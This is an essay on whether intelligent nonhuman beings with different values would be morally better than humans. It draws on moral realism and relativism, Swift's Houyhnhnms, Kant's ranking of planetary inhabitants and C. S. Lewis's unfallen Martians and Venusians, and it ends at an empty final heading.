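# Whether beings with other values would be morally better than us

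## What "different", "better" and "flawless" mean

Writers, theologians, philosophers and scientists have long speculated about intelligent beings other than humans, and many have supposed that such beings would be morally better than people. The philosopher Tim Mulgan notes in *The ethics of ET* that from the 17th to the 19th century informed observers generally assumed the universe was full of inhabited planets. Immanuel Kant and, much later, C. S. Lewis wrote of sinless creatures on other planets, and Jonathan Swift wrote of a nation of virtuous, rational horses on Earth. More recently, scientists who search for signals from other civilisations have argued over whether an old civilisation would be kind. Others have given reasons for doubt. Charles Darwin asked what sort of conscience a bee would have, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that intelligence can serve more or less any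 goal.

The everyday form of the belief is quick and mostly unspoken. The novelist Liu Cixin describes it in an afterword that Vacchablogga's *Moral realism and alien invasions* (2019) quotes: people look up at the stars, turn sentimental, and suppose that anyone out there must obey "universal, noble, moral constraints". Liu thinks people should assume the worst of strangers in space instead. Spelled out, the hopeful reasoning has four steps:

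1. They are older or cleverer than we are.
2. So their morality is more developed than ours.
3. So they are better than we are, perhaps faultless.
4. So they will be kind to us.

Each step needs its own argument. Superior technology is the easiest to grant, at least for visitors, since Bernard Williams notes in *The Human Prejudice* that his imagined aliens managed to reach us. But a moral code can grow longer and more refined, as tax law does, without getting closer to being right. A species can be morally far better than humans and still have faults. Even a being with no faults might have a view of what is good for humans that no human shares.

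### Different, better, and higher in status

Two kinds of beings differ morally when they hold different values or rules of conduct. That is all "moral difference" means here, and it leaves open which side has things right, if either does. It need not even amount to a disagreement. Moral realists, whose view comes up below, argue that people disagree only when their claims contradict each other, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) uses to separate disagreement from mere difference. A species that mourns its dead in silence and a species that mourns them with a feast differ, and each may think the other's custom perfectly proper for the other. (Whether an alien word that translators render as "good" means what the English word means is a separate dispute, one that readers of Eliezer Yudkowsky's story "Three Worlds Collide" know well.)

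One being is morally superior to another when it does better by some moral standard, whether in what it knows, what it wants or what it does. It can do better in one of these respects without doing better in the others. A species that worked out ten thousand years ago that slavery is wrong, and still keeps slaves, has more moral knowledge than most human societies in history without behaving better. Rescuers who want only the good of everyone they meet may unknowingly bring food that poisons those they are trying to help. Solitary grazers that meet once a year have a cleaner record than humans because they have hardly anyone to wrong, but we wouldn't look to them for guidance on justice. So the claim that other beings are better than us is incomplete unless it specifies what they are better at and by whose standard.

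Having different, better or flawless values is not the same as having a higher moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that there are reasons to treat it in some ways and not in others. Full moral status brings a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or causing it to suffer, and on some accounts strong reasons to help it and treat it fairly. A seven-year-old has full status even though adults may overrule her for her own good. A swindler has as much status as a saint, because status concerns what others owe to a being and not how well it behaves.

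*Superhuman Moral Standing*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, describes three ways a being might have higher moral standing than a human. It might have far more of something that already counts, such as the capacity for pleasure or for reasoning. It might have some capacity that humans cannot conceive of, as a sea turtle cannot conceive of cryptocurrency. Or it might split and merge in ways that make the rule of counting each person once unworkable. Schwitzgebel also gives a good reason to doubt the first. We don't give extra weight to people who feel more intensely or reason better, which suggests that there is a threshold above which greater capacities make no difference. If so, a superhuman would be our equal in standing. Writers on human enhancement use the word "post-person" for a being whose moral capacities, and perhaps whose status, exceed ours, but greater moral capacities may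 not bring higher status. Higher standing also doesn't guarantee good character, since a being might deserve priority over a human, as a human does over a frog, and still be immoral.

### Flawless by whose standard

A flawless being never makes a wrong moral judgement and never fails to act on a right one. This definition is ambiguous, because "wrong" and "right" could mean by the being's own standard or by a standard that holds for everyone, if there is one.

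An imaginary people on a cold moon with little food believe that anyone who can no longer work must stop eating. Their judges weigh each case carefully and take no bribes, families never hide their elderly relatives, and people who become unable to work promptly report themselves and stop eating. They never misjudge or shirk what they see as their duty, so they are flawless by their own standard. By any standard that most humans would consider valid for everyone, they consistently do something dreadful. If a weaker-willed people had the same rule, some families would hide their elderly relatives, and fewer people would starve.

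Conscientiousness is therefore poor evidence of being right. Dancy (2011) makes this point about humans in *Moral realism*. However carefully and honestly people think about what to do, nothing guarantees that they reach the correct answer. Even unanimous agreement that an action is right doesn't make it right, he writes, any more than agreeing that a bomb is safe makes it safe.

### How realists and relativists understand "better than us"

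Dancy's remark assumes that there is a correct answer for people to miss. Moral realism, in the sense relevant here, is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone, human or alien, thinks of them. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines realism more broadly, as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. Some accounts add that these facts don't depend on what people think.) For this kind of realist, "they are better than us" is like "they are better at astronomy than us" in that it is either true or false, and could be true even if every human denied it. Humans might have the backward morality, and might learn this from aliens.

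Realism also gives some support to the idea that aliens would share human moral beliefs. Vacchablogga compares morality to physics. Intelligent aliens have probably discovered that nothing travels faster than light, because that truth is there for anyone to find. If the wrongness of enslaving intelligent creatures is there to find as well, they have a fair chance of having discovered it too. If morality depends on us, as what is funny or tasty does, their agreement would be more of a coincidence, though similar evolutionary pressures could still produce some. This seems right, but it shows only that agreement is more likely if realism is true. Aliens who are good at physics might still fail to discover moral truths.

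Moral relativists deny that there is one moral standard for everyone. Their view is stronger than the observation that societies differ deeply over morals, which a realist can accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines relativism as the claim that the truth or justification of moral judgements is relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Gilbert Harman compares right and wrong to motion, saying that an act is wrong only in relation to some moral framework, just as an object moves only in relation to some background.

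A relativist who hears "they are better than us" has to ask which framework the speaker has in mind. Most relativists apply the standard of whoever is judging, a position called appraiser relativism. On this view, humans who call aliens better mean better by human standards. Beings with truly foreign values will tend to do badly by those standards, unless they happen to follow our rules more faithfully than we do, and they may say just as truly that humans do badly by theirs. Agent relativists judge each group by its own standard. Oddly, the people of the cold moon then come out ahead of every human society, because they never break their own rules.

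Harman adds that a set of moral demands applies to a being only if that being has strong reasons to adhere to it. He describes asking students to suppose that invulnerable Martians land who do not care about humans at all and have no reason to refrain from harming them. He then asks whether it would be wrong of the Martians to harm us. Some students say no. Others say yes, but take it back when Harman points out that the Martians have no reason to refrain. Still others take "no reason" to mean "no selfish reason" and don't see how the Martians could lack a moral one. Harman treats that last reply as a strong sign that the student is not a relativist. On his own definition, the Martians could kill everyone on Earth without doing anything wrong, and in that sense they would be flawless.

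### From knowing to doing

Suppose the realist is right and the aliens know more about right and wrong than humans do. Whether they behave better depends partly on how moral judgement connects with motive. Motivational internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges an act right thereby has at least some motive to do it. Bromwich (2013) stresses that internalists take this connection to be necessary, not just usual. They can appeal to a strong intuition that someone who calls a thing good but has no inclination in its favour is either insincere or hasn't understood the word. Externalists, who reject this view, point to psychopaths and people with depression, who seem able to judge sincerely that they ought to do something without feeling any motivation to do it.

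Even if the internalists are right, their view supplies less than the hopeful reasoning needs, because the motive may be weak. Plato, as J. L. Mackie read him, thought that rulers who knew the Good could safely hold unchecked power, because that knowledge alone would overcome every contrary inclination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), contemporary philosophers uniformly reject a claim that strong, and realists don't need it, because someone can grasp a moral fact and still suffer from weakness of will. Internalism also covers whatever a being judges right, correctly or not, so the people of the cold moon fit it perfectly.

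Mulgan explores a much stronger link between knowledge and motive, in what he calls a very speculative argument. Perhaps any civilisation that understands the universe well enough to reshape it on a large and lasting scale must also discover objective values, and perhaps that discovery changes what any rational being wants. Advanced aliens would then agree about what matters and live accordingly. But Mulgan uses the idea to explain why humans see no sign of such civilisations, so the aliens must hold values that lead them to live unnoticed. His candidates include a wish to contemplate the universe without interfering in it, and even a conviction that nothing is worth doing. Such beings could be right about everything, always act on what they know, and have no interest in anything humans care about.

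### Kind to us

Benevolence towards us means wanting what is good for humans as humans understand it. The qualifier "as humans understand it" matters most, as Williams shows with a piece of science fiction. His aliens are reasonable and extremely benevolent, and they have run peaceful societies more successfully than we have. They have learned from experience that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to instability, so they propose to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Williams adds that such aliens might conclude, after fair-minded study, that human prejudices are beyond reform and that things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone.

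He does not claim that informed and benevolent aliens would think this. He is challenging the moral philosopher who wants to set aside all loyalty to one's own species. He argues that such a philosopher, if reluctant to go along with the aliens, could not rule out that the reluctance was another self-serving prejudice. The philosopher can consistently reply that humans ought to give way if the aliens really are right, but in doing so concedes that being good and being good to us are different things.

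In the table, "better" means better by a standard that holds for everyone, supposing that there is one.

| Imagined beings | Better than us? | Flawless? | Kind to us? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescuers who never err and who give humans the help they ask for | Yes | Yes, by a standard for everyone | Yes |
| Williams's managers, if they are right about humans | Yes | Yes, by a standard for everyone | No |
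| Peaceable neighbours who sometimes lose their temper, and who take in human refugees | Yes | No | Yes |
| Honest recluses who never make war and who ignore a distress call from Earth | Yes | No | No |
| Hosts who never break their code, which commands lavish care for strangers and allows the torture of servants | No | By their own standard only | Yes |
| The people of the cold moon, who would hold humans to their rule as well | No | By their own standard only | No |

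A human visitor would be most likely to misjudge the hosts, because the visitor sees how they treat guests but may never see how they treat servants.

The independence has limits. A being without fault by a standard that holds for everyone must be better than humans, because humans have faults. Williams's alien managers belong in the table only if that standard permits what they plan. Someone who believes that any such standard must protect humans as they are, peculiarities included, would remove that row. She would have to argue from what morality requires, because the aliens' age and intelligence do not settle the matter.

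## The rational horses of Gulliver's Travels

In Part IV of Jonathan Swift's satire *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), the narrator, an English ship's surgeon named Lemuel Gulliver, spends three years among the Houyhnhnms, a nation of rational horses. He sees them at their best and at their worst, and watches how they treat strangers, servants and the Yahoos, the filthy, quarrelsome beasts with human bodies that pull their sledges. He leaves convinced that the horses are perfect.

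### What Gulliver admires

Mutineers leave Gulliver in an unknown country, and on his first day ashore he meets two horses that behave so sensibly that he assumes somebody trained them. He infers that if the inhabitants surpass other people as much as these horses surpass other horses, they "must needs be the wisest people upon earth". This comforts him, and he goes looking for a house. The inhabitants turn out to be the horses themselves, and the house he finds belongs to the grey one, whom Gulliver soon calls his master.

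The word "Houyhnhnm" means a horse and, by its etymology, "the perfection of nature". Friendship and benevolence are the horses' chief virtues, and they treat a stranger from the far end of the country like a next-door neighbour. When one district runs short of food, the others unanimously agree to supply it. The horses have no words for power, government, war, law or punishment. They have no word for lying either, so Gulliver's master calls it saying "the thing which was not". He argues that speech exists to pass on information, and that a liar leaves the listener worse off than ignorant. The horses hardly ever argue, because they see immediately what is reasonable, as Gulliver thinks anyone must when passion and self-interest don't get in the way.

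Within a year, Gulliver resolves never to return to humankind. The horses later send him away. Back in England, he wishes they would send some of their own to civilise Europe by teaching it honour, truth, temperance and benevolence, though he implies that they have neither the means nor the inclination.

### What a reader may count against them

The Houyhnhnms have only ever debated one question, which is whether to exterminate the Yahoos. A member of their assembly argues for it, saying that Yahoos are dirty and malicious, steal milk, kill cats and trample the oats. He recalls a tradition that the horses once rounded up the whole herd, killed the older ones and kept the young as draught animals. Gulliver's master proposes castrating the young Yahoos instead, a milder idea that he admits he got from Gulliver. This would make them docile and would end the species "without destroying life".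 Gulliver never reports what the assembly decided.

The master's plan is odd, because he was outraged when Gulliver first told him that Europeans geld horses to make them tame. Gulliver had also told him that European horses have no more reason than Yahoos do. If the master believed that, he can't have been objecting that gelding wrongs a rational creature. He seems to have objected because the victims were horses. The Houyhnhnms' benevolence is "universal to the whole race", but that race is their own, and the master shows the same loyalty to his species that Bernard Williams defended in humans. VoegelinView's *What Makes us Human* notes that the horses live peacefully alongside most other species, which makes their cruelty to the Yahoos harder to attribute to indifference.

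They also rank one another by coat colour. White, sorrel and iron-grey horses are servants for life, and a match outside one's own colour group would be considered "monstrous and unnatural". The master, a dapple grey and so one of the superior colours, explains that these horses are born with less talent and less capacity to improve. Noble couples stop at one foal of each sex, while servants may have three of each so that noble families have enough domestics. Swift gives readers little chance to check the claim about talent, but the most affectionate horse in the story is a servant, a sorrel nag who keeps calling "Take care of thyself, gentle Yahoo" from the shore as Gulliver sails away.

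Two other customs trouble many readers, though it is less clear that they are faults. The horses feel no special fondness for their own foals. They bring them up carefully because reason tells them to, and a couple with two males will exchange one with a couple who have two females. They don't grieve either. A mare who arrives late for a visit explains that her husband died that morning and that she had to consult her servants about where to put the body. She is as cheerful as anyone else for the rest of the day. But the foals come to no harm, and a dying horse feels no pain, usually knows the date about ten days ahead, and visits his friends to say a solemn goodbye. These customs may show only that the horses differ from us, whereas their treatment of the Yahoos harms the Yahoos.

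The Houyhnhnms' assembly objects that Gulliver's master keeps a Yahoo almost as if he were a Houyhnhnm. It "exhorts" the master either to work Gulliver like the other Yahoos or to make him swim home. Those who know Gulliver reject the first option because a Yahoo with some reason might lead the rest in night raids on the cattle, although he has done nothing of the kind in three years. Gulliver can't swim a league, and he guesses that the nearest land is more than a hundred leagues away. His master gives him two months and servants to help him build a boat, and says that he would have been content to keep him for life. Gulliver faints, then says that he cannot blame the assembly, although a less severe decision might also have been consistent with reason.

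Gulliver covers the boat with Yahoo skins, makes the sail from the skins of young ones because they are softer, and seals the cracks with Yahoo fat. By this time he regards himself as a Yahoo too. Nothing in his account suggests that the materials disturb him or the horses who help him.

### Orwell's objection

George Orwell wrote the best-known attack on the Houyhnhnms in "Politics vs. Literature" (1946). He calls them "dreary beasts" and thinks the point too widely accepted to need arguing. He also objects to how their society works. The horses have no law and, in theory, no compulsion, so behaviour is controlled only by public opinion, which Orwell thinks is less tolerant than any legal system. He argues that people who have to obey a list of prohibitions can still be eccentric in whatever the list leaves out, but being expected to follow "reason" or "love" puts them under constant pressure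 to think and act exactly as their neighbours do. Orwell concludes that the Houyhnhnms have reached the highest stage of totalitarian organisation, where conformity is so general that nobody needs a police force.

Gulliver's expulsion supports Orwell's view that the horses are under pressure to conform. An admirer of the horses could answer that they simply see the same truth, like mathematicians who agree about a proof. But Gulliver's master did not see that Gulliver had to go, and he gave way after his neighbours pressed him every day. The horses also maintain that nobody can disobey reason without giving up the claim to be a rational creature, so a dissenter has no respectable way to say that the assembly has made a mistake.

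Orwell also compares the Yahoos' place in this society to that of the Jews in Nazi Germany. But he finds it hard to sympathise with Yahoos, so he doesn't think their treatment is what makes the horses unattractive. He dislikes the horses because he thinks their "Reason" is really a desire for death. They avoid passion, keep their numbers constant and want only for the same life to continue indefinitely. This seems overstated. A quiet life that bores human readers may suit horses, and these horses hold races, compose poems about friendship, enjoy company and are cheerful hosts. Orwell mentions the athletics and the poetry but discounts them.

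### The hard and soft readings

Orwell assumes that Swift approved of the Houyhnhnms, but many scholars think Swift was laughing at them, or at Gulliver for worshipping them. Rodino (1991), in *Splendide Mendax*, describes the two camps, which the critic James L. Clifford named "hard" and "soft". On the hard reading, Gulliver speaks for Swift, the horses sincerely embody high ideals, and the Yahoos show how low people sink when they stop pursuing them. On the soft reading, Swift is satirising frustrated idealists like Gulliver, and the horses are an unworkable ideal or even ridiculous. Rodino counted about 60 per cent of critics on the soft side.

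The hard reading is the older one. Eighteenth-century critics generally agreed that Swift and Gulliver both meant to attack human nature, and disagreed mainly about whether this did readers any good. Much of the satire also depends on the horses' virtues, because European wars, lawsuits and ministers look worst beside a people who don't need them. Swift even shared some of the horses' opinions. Gulliver's horse master thinks it monstrous to educate females differently from males, except in some household matters, and Orwell notes that Swift insisted on the same education for women. Bullard (2023), in *Philosophical tale*, quotes a letter in which Swift told the poet Alexander Pope that he had built the whole book on a "great foundation of Misanthropy".

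The best evidence for the soft reading is Don Pedro de Mendez, the Portuguese captain who takes Gulliver aboard after the horses expel him. Don Pedro feeds and clothes him, puts up with his insults, lends him twenty pounds and persuades him to go home to his family. Gulliver can barely stand his smell. He faints when his wife embraces him, and later spends at least four hours a day talking to two stallions in his stable. He rails against human pride shortly after calling himself "an author perfectly blameless". He also supports his vow of truthfulness with two lines of Latin from Virgil's *Aeneid*, spoken by the Greek Sinon as he lies to the Trojans to make them take in the wooden horse. Swift published the first edition, *Travels into several remote nations of the world*, under Gulliver's name, and can hardly have chosen those lines by accident.

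This evidence shows that Gulliver is a poor judge of people. It is weaker evidence that Swift thought the horses ridiculous, because a foolish man can draw foolish conclusions from a good example. Swift's letters don't settle the question either. In another letter that Bullard quotes, Swift denied hating mankind and said that the real haters were those, like Pope, who expected people to be reasonable and were angry when they weren't. He wrote that he was no angrier with people than with a kite that had flown off with one of his chickens. The Houyhnhnm master likewise blames Yahoos no more than he blames a bird of prey. But unlike Swift, the master is especially horrified by creatures that claim to reason and still behave badly.

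Perhaps we don't have to choose between the two readings. According to the teaching page *Gulliver's Travels: Controversy*, the critic Raymond Bentman argued that scholars wrongly expect every satire to recommend an alternative to what it attacks. Swift could have used the horses to shame Europeans without wanting anyone to live like a horse. Denis Donoghue makes a related point in *The brainwashing of Lemuel Gulliver*, using a distinction from the critic Wayne Booth. When Gulliver offers to make cannon for a peaceful king, readers need only one step to see that Swift is mocking Europe. In the voyage to the Houyhnhnms, they take that step and still can't be sure what Swift means. Swift probably admired much about the horses and also saw that Gulliver's devotion to them was mad.

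### What invented horses can show

Even if scholars settled what Swift thought, they would learn nothing about how often real intelligent beings are honest, or cruel to other species. Swift invented the horses and arranged their country to make Europe look bad. He decided that the horses would have no diseases and that Yahoos would be disgusting.

Swift's horses reason clearly, never lie and live in peace with one another, yet they calmly discuss wiping out the Yahoos. His description seems coherent, so even as fiction it gives some reason to doubt that beings with those virtues could not discuss exterminating another species. A moral realist might reply that the description is incoherent, because a fully rational being would see that cruelty to Yahoos is wrong, so Swift's horses are not really rational. That may be right, but she then needs an argument that reason rules out such cruelty.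 She can no longer treat the horses' good manners and clear thinking as evidence that they would avoid it.

### Good, or only untested?

Gulliver says that the Houyhnhnms are no prouder of their virtues than he would be of having both arms and legs. He means it as praise, but it also suggests that they were born good and didn't have to work at it. They have no money, the horses he describes always have enough to eat, and the master needs several days of explanation before he understands why anyone would commit a crime. This raises the question of whether they are good or have simply never been tempted to be bad. Theologians face a similar question about creatures that have never sinned.

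Lack of temptation doesn't show that a being lacks virtue. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a horse who would tell the truth even if it greatly harmed her is honest even if the truth never does harm her. But observers can't tell her apart from a horse who tells the truth only because lying has never occurred to her. Both are perfectly reliable in ordinary times, so the difference hardly matters to a neighbour then. It matters a great deal once somebody arrives who can explain what lies are for, because the second horse might then start to lie.

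As Gulliver describes European warfare, the master tells him to stop, partly because he fears that ears used to such abominable words might come to hear them "with less detestation". He may have been right to worry. Although he is horrified to learn from Gulliver that people castrate horses, he later recommends that his government do the same to Yahoos. This isn't a clear case of corruption, because the assembly was already considering something worse, which was exterminating the Yahoos.

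The horses face no temptation to steal from one another, but their virtue is tested by their complete power over the Yahoos and by the arrival of Gulliver, a harmless stranger who depends on them. Beings with power over others are often tempted to use it badly, and by most human standards the horses do. Europeans have no grounds for feeling superior, since Gulliver describes colonists who murder people who welcomed them and drive out or destroy the rest. The horses are more honest than Europeans and more peaceful among themselves, but they look much more like Europeans in how they treat outsiders.

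### A standard that leaves things out

Gulliver lives with all this for three years and sees no fault, partly because he judges the horses by their own rules. Their code is gentler than that of the people of the cold moon, but it barely covers the Yahoos. It requires benevolence towards Houyhnhnms and treats rank by colour as natural, so a horse who castrates a Yahoo or keeps a sorrel as a servant breaks no rule.

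The horses' vocabulary makes the gap hard to notice. They can call something bad only by adding the word "Yahoo" to it, whether it is a servant's folly, a sharp stone or a badly built house. To complain that the assembly was cruel to the Yahoos, a horse would have to say that the assembly was being Yahoo, which would sound like nonsense or a joke. Bullard writes more generally that the poverty of their intellectual system "is one with the apparent perfection of their reasoning".

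A clean record is therefore evidence of good conduct only in the matters the rules cover. A driver whose only rule is to stay under the speed limit can obey it for forty years while running red lights. If aliens truthfully reported that none of them had broken their moral code in ten thousand years, we would need to ask what the code covered, and in particular whether it covered beings like us.

The Houyhnhnms could object that every standard leaves something out, and that outsiders may care about the wrong things. Human morality has no rules about the feelings of gravel, and nobody considers that a flaw. So a critic has to show that the Yahoos matter, not just that the horses ignore them. Swift's story contains some evidence that they do. When Gulliver's master takes away one Yahoo's hoard of shining stones as an experiment, the Yahoo howls, stops eating and pines until he gets it back.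 Gulliver also describes catching a three-year-old Yahoo, mainly to report how badly it smelled. When it screams, a troop of adults comes running, but they stay back once they find that it is safe.

The horses don't always follow their own rules. They say that reason teaches them to affirm or deny only what they are certain of. Yet when Gulliver first says that he came from across the sea, his master replies that there can be no country there, and that Gulliver must be mistaken or saying "the thing which was not." The master later changes his mind and tells the assembly that the first Yahoos came from over the sea. Gulliver records both statements but never says that his master was wrong.

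## Sinless inhabitants of other planets in Kant and C. S. Lewis

Gulliver thinks Swift's horses are a better species than humans. Four centuries earlier, the English friar William of Ockham had considered whether God could make such beings. Kracher (2006), in *Meta-Humans and Metanoia*, traces the idea back to Augustine, who claimed that God could create a sinless human if he wanted to. Ockham extended this to the inhabitants of other worlds. They might be free from original sin, the flaw that Christians believe humans inherited from the Fall, when Adam and Eve disobeyed God. They would then be "better in essential goodness" than we are.

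"Essential" is a technical word here. Pini explains in *Scotus on the Possibility of a Better World* how two 13th-century theologians, Bonaventure and Thomas Aquinas, understood it. They thought a horse could run faster and still be a horse, but would become something else if it gained reason, because lacking reason was part of being a horse. Similarly, essentially better beings would be better because of the kind of thing they are. By contrast, a village where nobody steals for a century may only be lucky or prosperous. Its people have the same nature as other people, and their grandchildren may steal.

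Freedom from original sin may not be enough to make an alien better in essence. Pini notes that medieval thinkers believed the Fall had damaged human nature without changing its essence, so Adam was just as human before it as after. An unfallen alien could therefore have a nature like ours, but undamaged. To be better in essence, it would need something that even Adam lacked, such as an inability to sin. According to Kilcullen, in *Ockham's Philosophical Theology*, Ockham denied that humans share any one thing called human nature, and thought there were only individual humans who resemble one another. So he presumably meant that each alien would be better in itself, not that they would all share something superior.

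Being better in essence is also far from being flawless. Aquinas thought that the gap between God and any creature is infinite, so God could always make a better creature than the best one so far. Ockham was describing what God could do, and he apparently gave no hint of what life among such beings would be like.

The 15th-century theologian William Vorilong was a little more definite. Logic Museum's *Talk:William Vorilong* quotes his answer to the question of whether people on another world have sinned as Adam did. He says no, because they don't descend from Adam and so could not have contracted his sin. This clears them only of what they might have inherited. People whose parents left no debts can still run up their own. Other theologians drew bolder conclusions. Kracher repeats a story about the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who found it embarrassing that some of them thought a flying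 saucer's crew might be unkillable, provided that original sin had never reached their home world. (Christians have traditionally regarded human death as a result of the Fall.)

### Kant's ranking of the planets

In Part III of *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755), Immanuel Kant compares the inhabitants of different planets and tries to work out where the better ones live. He wrote the book, which is mostly about how the planets formed, thirty years before his famous books on ethics. He thinks that most planets are already inhabited and that the rest eventually will be.

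Kant argues that people get all their ideas through their bodies and think well only when their nerves and fluids move easily, which is why the mind matures with the body and slows down in old age. Human bodies consist of coarse, sluggish matter that makes thinking tiring, so people settle for hasty opinions and let their passions govern them. Kant blames both error and vice on this laziness. He then argues that a creature's body has to suit the amount of heat it gets from the Sun. Venusians would freeze on Earth, and we would dry up on Venus. Creatures far from the Sun must consist of lighter, more elastic matter that a little heat can set in motion. Kant concludes that the farther from the Sun creatures live, the faster and more clearly they think.

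Kant places humans in the middle of his ranking of planetary inhabitants. The inhabitants of Jupiter or Saturn would look at Isaac Newton as we look at an ape, while on Venus or Mercury a Greenlander or a "Hottentot" would pass for a Newton. Kant evidently ranked human peoples too. He thinks the inhabitants of the outer planets would also be morally better, because sufficiently clear ideas attract a mind more than the pleasures of the senses do and can therefore keep the senses in check.

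Kant had some evidence for his view. Newton had calculated that Jupiter and Saturn are much less dense than Earth, which fitted Kant's theory that heavy matter had sunk towards the Sun. Jupiter turns once in ten hours, and Kant points out that a human there would have hardly any daylight left after waking up, dressing and eating, while quicker creatures would have enough time. The outer planets also have more moons to light their nights, which he takes as a sign that nature has provided generously for the better beings. He also relied on the old idea of a chain of being, in which creatures form an unbroken series from almost nothing up towards God, so there ought to be creatures above us as well as below us.

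Little of this is still accepted. Astronomers of the time could calculate the masses only of planets with known moons, so the trend in density was based on three planets. Earth is the densest planet in the solar system, and Neptune is denser than Saturn although it is three times as far from the Sun. Jupiter and Saturn have no solid surface, and nobody has confirmed life anywhere but on Earth. Even a perfect trend would not have supported Kant's conclusion, because nobody can tell from a planet's average density what its animals' nerves are made of. His step from clear thinking to virtue is also weak. He assumes that a clear enough idea of what is right will overcome desire, much as Plato supposedly did about his rulers. He gives no reason why this should be truer on Saturn than on Earth, and a quicker mind might also find excuses more quickly.

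Kant tentatively suggests that the capacity to sin may belong to a middle position between wisdom and unreason. The inhabitants of the outer planets may be too wise to sin, and those nearest the Sun may be too bound to matter to be responsible for what they do. That leaves the inhabitants of Earth and perhaps Mars, who have enough intelligence to resist temptation but not enough to resist it reliably. Kant includes Mars so that we can have the painful comfort of fellow sufferers. He leaves the idea to readers who enjoy unprovable speculation more than he does.

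This suggestion doesn't depend on Kant's astronomy. If he is right, two very different sorts of creature could be sinless. His Saturnians see too clearly to sin, while his Mercurians, like oysters, are incapable of sinning and might do one another terrible harm without being to blame for it. We would therefore need to know whether a planet's inhabitants were capable of sinning before admiring them for never doing so.

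Late in life Kant was more cautious. Clark (2026), in *Kant's Aliens*, quotes a passage from Kant's *Anthropology* (1798) saying that nobody can give an account of the character of the human species, because that would require comparing two species of rational beings from experience, and we know only one. By that standard, the younger Kant had no basis for ranking humans in the middle among rational beings.

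### Lewis's Mars and Venus

The novelist and Christian apologist C. S. Lewis went further than Ockham or Kant by describing in detail how sinless beings might live. In *Out of the Silent Planet* (1938) and *Perelandra* (1943), an Englishman named Ransom visits Mars and then Venus. In David Darling's summary, Mars has had no Fall, Venus avoids one, and Earth, the silent planet of the first title, is isolated by divine decree.

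Three intelligent species share Mars, which they call Malacandra. Kracher describes them as having enough of everything, managing their resources wisely and having no more young than they can feed. Malacandra is dying and its resources are dwindling, yet nobody feels any pressure to grab what is left. The inhabitants don't seem to need much self-control, because they don't want more than they have. One of them explains to Ransom that remembering a pleasure is part of the pleasure, so he sees no point in repeating it again and again.

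Ransom notices how different he is when he reaches Venus. After eating a delicious fruit, he wants another just for the taste, though he is no longer hungry, and he feels that he shouldn't have it. He wonders whether this "itch for repetition", as Lewis called it, might be the root of all evil. Kracher explains the itch as a wish to possess an experience that should come only once, and so to escape from time and be a little like God. It isn't quite greed, though greed can grow out of it. Readers without Lewis's beliefs may see nothing wrong with a second piece of fruit. The Malacandrans certainly differ from us here, but whether this makes them better depends on whether the itch is itself a fault or only leads to faults. Kracher accepts at least that it inclines people to do wrong.

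*Perelandra* also takes up a question raised by Swift's horses, whether good creatures are good only because they have never been tempted. The first woman of Venus lives on floating islands, and God has forbidden her to spend a night on the fixed land. Weston, a physicist from Earth whose body an evil spirit has taken over, tries day after day to persuade her to disobey. She holds out, so her goodness passes a harder test than any the Malacandrans face in the earlier book. But Ransom fears that the pressure will eventually wear her down and ends it by killing Weston, so readers never learn whether she would have held out without him.

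Lewis's planets also have eldila, who are more or less angels. Kracher uses them in comparing two kinds of fictional alien. Godlike aliens, such as those in Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, are practically all-powerful, completely rational and kind. Humanlike aliens, such as the wheeled creatures and five-sided crabs of David Brin's Uplift novels, are confused and diverse, sometimes belligerent and sometimes cooperative. In Brin's stories, nobody can claim moral superiority on the basis of a higher form of rationality.

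Lewis was a Christian and Sagan an atheist, yet Kracher finds the eldila and Sagan's aliens effectively indistinguishable. He thinks invented aliens take on the philosophy of their inventors, and that for Sagan being benign meant being totally rational. That is a good reason not to treat either author's aliens as evidence about real ones. Kracher adds that we have to think of such powerful beings as benign, because otherwise we would not be alive to talk about them. This doesn't seem to follow, because such beings, if they exist, might have left us alone because they had never noticed us or didn't care.

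### What humans would do to them

Lewis also took unfallen aliens seriously outside his fiction, in his essay "Religion and Rocketry" (1958), which Distributed Proofreaders Canada (2021) has put online. He answers critics who say that if there are a million other races, Christians are absurdly arrogant to believe that God became human for our sake. Lewis replies that Christ came because humans were in a bad way, as a doctor visits the sick, so his coming is no sign of human merit.

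Lewis says that other races would pose a serious problem for Christians only if we knew the answers to five questions. Are there animals anywhere but on Earth? Do any of them have rational souls? Are any of those fallen, as we are? Has God denied them redemption through Christ? Is that the only possible way to redeem anyone? To have a rational soul, in Lewis's sense, a creature must be able to call something good without meaning only that it benefits itself or its own kind. Cleverness alone is not enough. He can imagine creatures who talk well but lack this ability, and others who have it but seem so simple that we would mistake them for mere animals. Swift's horses might fail this test, since their benevolence extends only to their own kind.

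Lewis doesn't claim to know whether other species are fallen, but he is sure that humans are. "Man destroys or enslaves every species he can", he writes, and he predicts that our first envoys will be greedy adventurers or ruthless technicians. They will treat weaker creatures as colonists treated Africans and Native Americans, while stronger ones would destroy them, and "very properly", in his view. If they meet an unfallen race, they will enjoy cheating it for a while, until its wisdom, courage and unanimity defeat them. He wonders whether the distances between worlds are "God's quarantine precautions". The Space Review's *C.S. Lewis and his Space Trilogy, then and now* quotes an earlier version of this fear from *Perelandra*, in which a man's obsession with space travel could open "a new chapter of misery for the universe".

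Lewis also imagines a happier meeting, with minds that surpass ours and can therefore come down to our level. He calls this a glorious dream, and says it is only a dream because we are fallen. He thinks that we would have to be good as well as the aliens, whereas people who hope for kind aliens usually suppose that the aliens' goodness is enough to keep us safe.

Lewis also worries about well-meaning visitors. Missionaries might fail to recognise an unfallen race. They might denounce as sins differences in behaviour that the creatures' history and biology fully justified, and try to teach beings from whom they ought to learn. Gulliver made the opposite mistake when he accepted the horses' cruelty as part of their perfection. In both cases the visitor needs more than good intentions to tell a strange custom from a bad one.

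### Kracher's evolutionary objection

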